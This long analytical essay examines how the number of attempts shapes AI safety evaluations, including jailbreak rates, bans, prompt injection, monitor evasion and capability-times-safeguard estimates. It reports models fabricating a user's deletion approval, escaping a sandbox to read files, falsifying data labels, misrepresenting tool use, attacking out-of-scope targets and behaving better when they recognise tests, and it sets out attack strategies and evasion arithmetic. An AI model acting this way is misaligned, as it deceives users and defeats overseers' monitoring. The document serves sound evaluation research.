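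Changing the collection of attacks can also change the score. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% within 15 attempts when the model launched. In the September card it was 4.8%, by which time Gray Swan's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% are therefore hard to compare. Their collections are nearly the same size, but the attacks may not be identical, and the companies used different safeguards.

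Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When Anthropic's cyber classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, it can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this weakness in the full product. These results are for Anthropic's previous model, as the company released Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

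Anthropic tests for cyber jailbreaks with an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. An automatic check determines whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as copying data out of a test system, so a vague but harmful-sounding answer doesn't count as a success. Anthropic runs the evaluation eight times per model, and Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5.

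External testers had larger budgets. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Many of those requests belonged to the same long attack, so there were fewer independent attempts than requests. In four sessions, however, testers got an exploit by splitting the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. Whether this counts as a failure of the safeguards depends on whether the test measures what Fable 5.1 will do by itself or what an attacker can achieve with its help.

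### What limits the number of attempts

Cost does little to limit simple attacks on chatbots. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 in total to try 100 variations of each request on GPT-4o. They got the model to comply with half of the requests, at about 11 cents per success. Long agent tasks and skilled human work cost much more, so for them a budget in hours or dollars is often more realistic than one in prompts.

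Blocking an attempt does not by itself prevent the next one, and an adaptive attacker can learn from the block what to change. Blocking limits the attacker more if the system also becomes stricter. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The chance of success, p, then falls after suspicious attempts, so a test that holds p constant may overstate the risk.

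Patching limits how long a successful attack remains useful. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and Anthropic works with external partners to find jailbreaks so that it can fix them. A fixed test set works well for checking that old problems have not returned, but it is much less informative about new jailbreaks, which an attacker may find the day after a patch.

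None of these controls apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer can't ban that person or patch their copy, so the number of attempts they can make is limited only by their time and computing power.

Bans also work differently in prompt injection, because the attacker may have no account with the AI company. The attacker can send the same email to 1,000 people. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of hijacking the recipient's agent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Banning the recipients would punish the victims, so the company has to recognise and block the message instead.

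### The chance of success before a ban

For jailbreaks through a user account, the chance of a ban can matter more than any fixed number of attempts. The earlier formula for attacks on a monitored network, p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q), applies here too, with d as the chance that a failure leads to a ban. If the attacker continues until a success or a ban, k has no limit and q^k shrinks to zero. Since q is (1 − p)(1 − d), the chance of success with one account becomes

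p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the chance of success before a ban is 0.01 / 0.0595, or 16.8%. With ten separate accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^10, or 84%.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 84% | 6 |
| 20% | 5% | 39% | 21 |
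| 50% | 2% | 18% | 51 |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 100 |

When the chance p that an attempt succeeds is much smaller than the chance d that a failed attempt leads to a ban, an attacker's chance of success with one account is roughly p/d. Halving p then helps about as much as doubling d. A developer who cites account bans as a safeguard should therefore measure d, for example by having testers attack the live system from ordinary accounts and recording when each ban occurs.

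The speed of bans is just as important. The formula assumes that a ban takes effect immediately. If an attacker can make 50 more attempts before the ban takes effect, the chance of success with one account rises from 17% to 50%. An automated attacker could make those attempts within minutes, so a review the next day would be too late.

Recognising returning attackers instead lowers their chance of success. Suppose the developer links each new account to the first, perhaps through payment details, and watches it closely enough to raise d from 5% to 50%. The chance of success over ten accounts then falls from 84% to 31%. Identity checks can also make new accounts harder to obtain, and the attacker needs six on average when d is 5%.

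Developers can't ban people after every refusal, because models also refuse harmless requests. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, someone who had 14 legitimate questions refused would have about an even chance of losing their account. Tests that report d should therefore also report the false ban rate among ordinary users, just as tests that report the refusal rate should also report over-refusal.

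The model also leaves out learning. An adaptive attacker's p may rise with each failure, and what they learn from a banned account still helps them on the next one. However, a success can itself trigger detection, which matters little if the attacker wanted a single answer but could stop a longer project.

### Attacks that have to work every time

Some attackers need more than one success. A person who sells a jailbreak wants it to work reliably for customers, and someone automating fraud may need thousands of harmful answers. pass^k can be informative when testing safeguards against such attackers.

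Hughes and colleagues found that when they reused a prompt that had worked once, it produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If attempts are independent, all five of five attempts would succeed 0.03% of the time, but at least one would succeed 67% of the time. A prompt too unreliable for use in a product can therefore still be a serious security problem. An attacker who needed thousands of attempts to find the prompt could expect another harmful answer after about five more.

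In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed. Under this rule, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points as k rose from 1 to 10. They present this as evidence that ordinary scores exaggerate how well attacks work.

But the drop came from the judge model. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the score was the same at every k. Their result is good evidence that randomness in the judge's verdicts can inflate a single-evaluation score, but only weak evidence about how consistently a target model obeys a jailbreak. Measuring that consistency would require a new response for each attempt. They also tested only open-weight models, so the size of the drop may not apply to products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

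An attacker who needs many successes may not need them in a row. Suppose a project requires ten harmful answers, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and failures carry no penalty. The attacker will need 50 attempts on average, although the chance of ten successes in the first ten attempts is only about one in ten million. If each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban, the chance of getting the next answer before a ban is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. The chance of getting all ten with one account is then about 0.83^10, or 16%.

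## Testing for misbehaviour by the model itself

A model can also misbehave without being asked, for example by deleting files without permission. Testers then have to treat the model itself as a possible adversary. Pass@1 understates this risk because a widely used model gets millions of opportunities to misbehave. Pass@k can overstate it because it assumes that the model can keep trying after a monitor has caught it. If a model is caught sabotaging the developer's work, the developer may well retrain or withdraw it.

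### Success before the first detection

Suppose each attempt at harm ends in one of three ways. It succeeds undetected with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, or it fails without anyone noticing. After an unnoticed failure, the model can try again with the same chances. The chance of an undetected success before the first detection is therefore

s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c).

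If s is 2% and c is 18%, this comes to 10%, whereas pass@1 would be 2% and pass@100 would be 87%. The formula resembles the one for a human attacker who risks a ban, except that detection here can end the whole deployment, not just one account.

If the number of attempts is unlimited, unnoticed failures affect only how long the process takes. With s at 0.2% and c at 1.8%, the chance of success before detection is still 10%, but the first success or detection comes after 50 attempts on average instead of five. If the model has only k opportunities, that chance is multiplied by 1 − (1 − s − c)^k. With five opportunities at the original rates, it is 6.7%.

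Some 2026 system cards, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1, give evasion as a rate per attempt under the best prompt found. That rate corresponds to s, the chance that an attempt succeeds undetected, but the risk depends just as much on c, the chance that an attempt is caught. If s is 2%, the chance of success before detection is 50% when the monitor catches another 2% of attempts, but only 2% when it catches all the rest. Only detections that people act on should count towards c. For example, if s is 2% and c is 18%, the chance of success is 10%. If reviewers dismiss half of the alerts, c falls to 9% and the chance of success rises to 18%.

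The estimate can also be much less precise than the number of runs suggests. Suppose 100 runs produce two undetected successes and 18 detections. The other 80 runs ended in neither, so the estimate of 10% is based on only 20 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%.

### When detection does not end the danger

The formula assumes that the first detection stops everything before any harm occurs. The table keeps s at 2% and c at 18% but relaxes that assumption in several ways.

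| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The first detection stops everything | 10% |
| The model makes 10 more attempts before anyone stops it | 26% |
| The model makes 50 more attempts before anyone stops it | 67% |
| Ten copies run, and a detection stops only the copy involved | 65% |
| One in six detections comes after irreversible harm | 25% |

With a delay of m attempts, the chance that the model succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^m, because it avoids any success only if it fails both before the detection and throughout the delay.

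The number of copies matters because a developer runs the same model for many users at once. If each of ten copies independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one detection stops every copy, the probability falls back to 10% when the copies act one after another. It is about 20% when all ten act at the same moment, because one copy may succeed in the same round that the monitor catches another.

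In the last row, 3 of the 18 percentage points are attempts that the monitor catches only after the damage is done. If the developer can restore the deleted files from a backup, these still count as catches. If the model has published a secret, they count as successes, and the chance becomes (2 + 3) / 20. This difference is a reason to make separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does for internal use of its models.

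Averages over tasks can mislead here too. Suppose that on half of the tasks s is 4% and c is 6%, while on the other half s is zero and c is 30%. The averages are again 2% and 18%. A model that is given a random task at each attempt has a 10% chance of success before detection. If each copy of the model stays on one task, the average chance is 20%. A model that could pick its task would have a 40% chance.

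### The best of several strategies

Testers who check whether a model could get past a monitor usually instruct it to try, and they may test several strategies. The average success rate across strategies is what to expect from a model that picks one at random. The success rate of the best strategy is a more cautious basis for a safety decision, because the model may know which strategy works.

Reporting only the highest score among several strategies biases the result upward. Suppose testers run ten strategies 50 times each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 10%. The highest of the ten scores will be about 17% on average, purely by luck. Testers can remove this bias by choosing the top-scoring strategy on one set of runs and then measuring it on a fresh set, which would bring the expected score back to 10%. If the strategies' true rates differ, the fresh score may still be lower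 than the best true rate, because noise in the first set can lead testers to choose a weaker strategy.

An overestimate in a safety test distorts comparisons between models. A new model tested with 20 strategies will tend to look more dangerous than an equally capable old one tested with five. The bias can also make a result look safer than it is, as when a developer tries several monitors on the same recorded attacks and reports the one that caught the most.

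Testers also need to decide what makes a strategy "best" before they choose one. A strategy that succeeds on 5% of attempts and is detected on 45% has a higher success rate per attempt than one that succeeds on 1% and is detected on 1%. But the second has a 50% chance of succeeding before it is detected, compared with 10% for the first.

### Rare misbehaviour without instructions

Tests that instruct a model to misbehave measure its ability to do so. Unprompted misbehaviour has to be measured separately, and it can be very rare. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

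As with refusals, the expected number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the volume of use, if the test and real use contain the same mix of situations. That condition is hard to meet because small changes in the situation can change the rate a lot. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could apparently reach the internet. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

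Rates from real use avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found that the model took such actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

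Such a rate is per completion, meaning a single response from the model, and a long agent task can involve hundreds of completions. If a task took 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, about 2% of tasks would include at least one. Anthropic gave the same upper limit, "fewer than 0.01%", for Opus 5, so readers can't tell from the two figures which model does this more often.

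Monitoring can undercount misbehaviour because rare events can go unnoticed, even in data that a tester already has. During external testing, Fable 5.1 once used a flaw in a tester's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. This was one case in thousands of trials. The tester then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity.

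### Forecasting from a smaller test

Developers would like to know before release about failures too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if no response has shown it. They estimate this probability by repeated sampling or calculate it from the model's token probabilities. They then extrapolate from the ten test queries most likely to produce the behaviour to the most likely query in a much larger set.

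The extrapolation assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The negative base-10 logarithm has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the forecast is 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

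Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

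They also tested misbehaviour without an attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They then forecast how often a system prompt would make the misaligned answer the more likely one, using samples in which none did. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method.

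An estimate with an error of that size is too imprecise for counting incidents, but a developer could still use it to judge whether to expect a problem. The largest deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that public models receive. The test and the simulated deployment also drew their queries from the same source, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

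### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation deals more directly with the mix of situations. It takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use after release.

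OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With those differences removed, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

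A forecast that took far less work did nearly as well overall. It assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was more accurate than the simulation for 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. A developer most needs to know about these changes, but can't identify them in advance without some such test.

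To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another language model simulating the tools. OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Model | Tasks flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% |

The improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although flags for searching for credentials became more common. With only 34 flags, Astra's true rate could be between about 0.04% and 0.09%, or roughly 430 to 880 flags in a million similar tasks. OpenAI cautions against applying the rate directly to the public product, because its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

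Neither model triggered a flag at the highest level of severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the usual upper limit for a test with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 55 in a million. OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would be expected 100 times in a billion.

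### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, but a model that recognises tests may not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models worked on a task that contained a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to say that the environment measured agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the result is tentative, but an effect of that size would outweigh most of the sampling errors discussed above.

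More runs can't correct this kind of error. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise as tests are informative. After 10,000 runs without misbehaviour, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would normally be 0.03%. If the model recognised 99% of them as tests, only 100 runs would count and the limit would be 3%.

Replayed conversations help because they look more like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests. The coding simulation for Astra was less convincing. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in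 which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them when it would have left real ones alone, a possibility the AI Security Institute raised about Astra's behaviour in the hacking exercises. The frequency with which a model recognises tests therefore doesn't show whether the measured rate is too high or too low. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little information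 about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Running the same tasks with and without a cue, as peralice did, gives a direct estimate of the effect, at least for cues that the tester can add or remove.

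## Combining capability and safety scores into one risk judgement

The risk from releasing a model depends on what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail, so a developer has to combine the two kinds of score. Suppose a model without safeguards completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and the safeguards let 2% of attempts through. Someone who tries once has a 0.2% chance of success (10% of 2%). For someone who keeps trying, the chance could be 2% or 86%, depending on how many attempts they make and whether a bypass (any method of getting past the safeguards) keeps working once found.

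### Four ways to pair the scores

The capability score is 10% with one attempt and 72% with 12, while the attack success rate is 2% with one attempt and 22% with 12. A developer could multiply either capability score by either attack success rate.

| | ASR@1 (2%) | ASR@12 (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (10%) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| pass@12 (72%) | 1.4% | 15.5% |

Each product is correct for a particular kind of actor and wrong for others.

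Pass@1 times ASR@1 (0.2%) is correct for someone who tries once and gives up. It understates the risk from anyone who retries.

A developer who combines a many-attempt capability score with an ordinary refusal rate gets pass@12 times ASR@1, which is 1.4%. This figure is correct for someone who has one chance to get past the safeguards and can then use the model freely for 12 attempts, such as an impostor who applies once for the filter exemptions that some developers give vetted customers. It is seven times too high for someone who makes a single attempt, and too low for someone who can also keep trying to get past the safeguards.

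Multiplying pass@1 by ASR@12 gives 2.2%. This fits a novice who keeps asking until one answer gets past the safeguards, then acts on it without being able to tell whether it is right. It understates the risk from an expert who can check every answer. The difference is small over 12 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts pass@1 times ASR levels off at 10%, while the expert's chance of getting a correct answer reaches 86%.

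Pass@12 times ASR@12 gives the correct chance of success (15.5%) for someone who has 12 attempts to find a lasting bypass and another 12 to use it. If the person has only 12 attempts in total, and each must get past the safeguards separately, the chance is 2.4%. The product is too high here because it includes cases in which, for example, the third attempt gets past the safeguards and the eighth would have solved the task, but no single attempt does both.

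### Whether a bypass keeps working

The 2.4% assumes that each attempt gets past the safeguards at random, independently of earlier attempts and of whether the model would have solved the task. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, so the chance of at least one success is 2.4% over 12 attempts and 86% over 1,000. An attacker needs 500 attempts on average to succeed once.

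If a bypass keeps working once found, the attacker clears the two hurdles one after the other. With m attempts to find the bypass and k attempts to use it, the chance of success is

(1 − 0.98^m) × (1 − 0.9^k).

With 200 attempts to find it and 12 to use it, the chance of success is 98% × 72%, or about 70%. The same 212 attempts would give only a 35% chance if both steps had to succeed in the same attempt. Separating the steps also reduces the average number of attempts needed from 500 to about 60.

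Many real bypasses lie between these cases. The random variations that Hughes and colleagues found worked only about 20% of the time when reused. At that rate, each use has a 2% chance of completing the task.

| How the bypass behaves | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt must get past the safeguards anew | 12 | 2.4% |
| Every attempt must get past the safeguards anew | 212 | 35% |
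| Every attempt must get past the safeguards anew | 1,000 | 86% |
| Once found, it works one time in five | 200 to find, 12 to use | 21% |
| Once found, it always works | 200 to find, 12 to use | 70% |

The fresh-decision model fails if a filter always treats the same text the same way, or if the attacker learns from refusals or loses the account. The lasting-bypass model fails if the developer fixes the weakness first, or if the bypass works for one question but not the next. It also underestimates the risk if somebody else has already published the bypass, because the attacker then skips the 200 attempts and starts with a 72% chance of success over 12 attempts.

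Anthropic is mainly concerned with lasting bypasses in the section of its February 2026 risk report on known biological and chemical weapons. It expects a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it prioritizes "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject and leave the model's abilities largely intact. It had earlier estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In February it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025, although fixing the jailbreaks it found privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

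If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, that rate resembles a single-attempt score. Someone who looks on one random day has a 10% chance of finding one, but someone who looks every day for a month has a 96% chance, if the available days fall at random. In practice, a jailbreak probably stays available for several days in a row until the developer fixes it, so the wait is less predictable but each jailbreak found is more useful.

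How much such a patient actor gains depends on how useful a short period of access is. Anthropic thinks sustained help matters far more than a single session, but says it isn't confident of this. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, argues that one interaction could be enough for someone held back by one particular obstacle.

All these calculations also assume that the safeguards are active for every attempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period when that assumption was false. According to thezvi, the traffic carried an internal-use flag and came from roughly 50,000 people. A bypass rate that Anthropic had measured with the classifiers on would not have applied to them.

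### What the multiplication leaves out

Averages can mislead even when every attempt is independent. Suppose that on half of the tasks the model succeeds 20% of the time and the safeguards let 4% of attempts through, while on the other half both figures are zero. The averages are still 10% and 2%, but a single attempt at a random task gets past the safeguards and succeeds 0.4% of the time, not the 0.2% found by multiplying the averages. If the safeguards fail only on tasks that the model can't do, that chance is zero. A developer who tests capabilities on one set of tasks and refusals on another can't tell these cases apart.

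Multiplying also assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as one without safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaking a model tended to make its answers less useful, and Anthropic's February report observed something similar in limited testing. But this loss may be disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Losses of those sizes would lower the 70% in the running example to about 55% and 68% respectively.

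The benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on an agent task, the average performance loss was 40%, so jailbreaks may still impair performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless recommend that developers not rely on a meaningful loss when they argue that a model is safe.

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by attacking the protected model and counting only the attempts that complete the task, but this takes many more runs. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce no success 67% of the time. In separate tests, 200 attempts at the task without safeguards and 200 at the safeguards would produce about 20 successes and four bypasses. Separate tests therefore need fewer runs, and a smaller combined test can check whether multiplying their results is reasonable.

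### Should the two sides use different scores?

There is a sensible case for using many attempts in capability tests and single attempts in refusal tests. A capability test is meant to find the upper limit of what people could do with the model. If it misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with weak protection, whereas an overestimate leads only to safeguards that come too early or are too strict. A refusal test measures how the model usually behaves, which developers need to know to predict harm in ordinary use and to compare versions. Developers also test jailbreaks separately, so they don't have to rely on the refusal rate alone to judge the risk from attackers.

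The argument fails when a developer uses the usual rate as evidence that the safeguards stop a determined actor. In the example, the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, yet someone who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. A high pass@12 matters only if the user is willing to try repeatedly, and that user will do the same against the safeguards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, similarly warns about single-attempt attack rates.

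Anthropic makes this distinction for its Constitutional Classifiers. The first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but the company asked separately whether it prevented universal jailbreaks. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, the rest could succeed through many unreliable tricks or through one trick that always works. Only a trick that always works would let an attacker continue for weeks without being blocked.

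The premise that capability tests can establish upper limits is also open to question. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that these tests can establish only lower limits, since nobody can show that testers have found the best way to use a model. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If each attempt in the original test had an independent 5% chance of success, twelve attempts would have raised the score to only 46%, so a tester who relied on retries alone could have missed much of the model's ability.

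Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can in principle assess misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. A helpful-only model gives testers such an advantage, as long as nobody steals it. Testers have no comparable advantage when they measure refusals, because attackers may later invent new jailbreaks.

### When many attempts on both sides exaggerate the risk

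Using many-attempt scores for both capability and safeguards can lead to the opposite error, overstating the risk. With 1,000 attempts at each hurdle, both scores in the example are practically 100%, and so is their product. That estimate is reasonable for someone who writes exploits on a private computer and can test each one automatically, but it is far too high for a novice who acts on the first answer that gets past the safeguards, because their chance of success is 10% however many times they ask.

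Retrying helps only if the actor can recognise a success, has the resources to try again and survives the failures. These conditions can hold for getting past the safeguard but not for carrying out the dangerous task, or the reverse. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has refused, and another prompt costs almost nothing, but finding out whether a laboratory procedure works may take weeks. The number of attempts assumed for each hurdle should therefore depend on what the actor can do there. If the actor has 200 attempts to find a bypass that keeps working, the chance of overall success depends mainly on how many of the model's answers the actor can test.

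| Answers the actor can try out | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 12 | 70% |

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, rates a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. The first rating is lower if the jailbreak produces many outputs of which only some work and choosing between them takes expertise, in which case the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

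### Testing with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies test each model both without safeguards and with them. The first test approximates the worst case, in which someone removes the safeguards or steals the model. The second gives a lower limit on what people can get from the product, because testers can't know every jailbreak. The paper distinguishes four outcomes.

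| Ability without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor needs stronger safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe behind a restricted API, with the model's weights well protected |
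| Dangerous | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

They tested this on four models from 2024, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability. GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, and a filter kept the 39 it classed as unsafe. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, uses illustrative thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance.

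| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the capability test but differ in the safety test. By these thresholds, o1 might be safe to offer through an API, while GPT-4o needs better safeguards first.

That conclusion depends on the number of attempts. If o1 complied with every request 10% of the time, a user who asked 12 times would get at least one compliant answer on 72% of the requests, and o1 would fall into the same group as GPT-4o. If it always complied with the same four requests and never with the rest, asking again would not change its score. Bowen and colleagues ask companies to show that attackers can't easily get around the safeguards, but they don't say how many attempts such a test should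 allow. Testing with and without safeguards provides the missing second score, but it doesn't make the two scores comparable.

One objection to the proposal is that it should be enough to show either that a model can't do anything dangerous or that nobody can get past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies also need to plan for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. They acknowledge that creating a version without safeguards is itself risky, since somebody might steal it, and recommend strict control of access.

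### Counting attempts across all actors

An actor's chance of success still doesn't account for the number of actors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They argue that capability thresholds alone aren't enough to tell how much a safeguard reduces risk, because nobody has measured the risk.

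A model of this kind should use single-attempt scores. If 100 people each made 50 independent attempts a year, with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, the expected number of successes would be ten a year. Using pass@12 in place of pass@1 would give 72, because pass@12 already includes retries and multiplying by the number of attempts counts them again.

The inputs are very uncertain. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor, and they disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results.

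Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a similar chain for novel biological and chemical weapons. As thezvi reports it, the company estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Thezvi asks how many actors there are and how many attempts each can make. The number of attempts matters because a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 41% over five independent attempts, so the result at the high end would be about four times as large.

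### Measuring safeguards in time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) ask how much more time attackers would need because of the safeguards and how many would give up as a result, instead of multiplying a capability score by a bypass rate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A red team, a group that the developer pays to attack the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. If r is the number of requests, Q the number per week that a novice would make of an unprotected model, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

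chance with safeguards after time r/Q + E(r) = chance without safeguards after time r/Q.

Suppose a novice who makes two requests a week has, without safeguards, a 72% chance of success after six weeks (12 requests). If evading the safeguards adds four weeks, the novice needs ten weeks to reach the same 72%. If half of novices would persist for six weeks but only a fifth for ten, the share who persist that long and succeed falls from 36% to 14%. Combining such figures over all lengths of time, then multiplying by the number of projects per year and the damage from each success, gives the expected annual harm.

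In this model, safeguards delay an attacker but don't lower the attacker's eventual chance of success, so they protect against people with limited patience. Clymer and colleagues restrict the argument to novices with less than $30,000. Bans also count as delay, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

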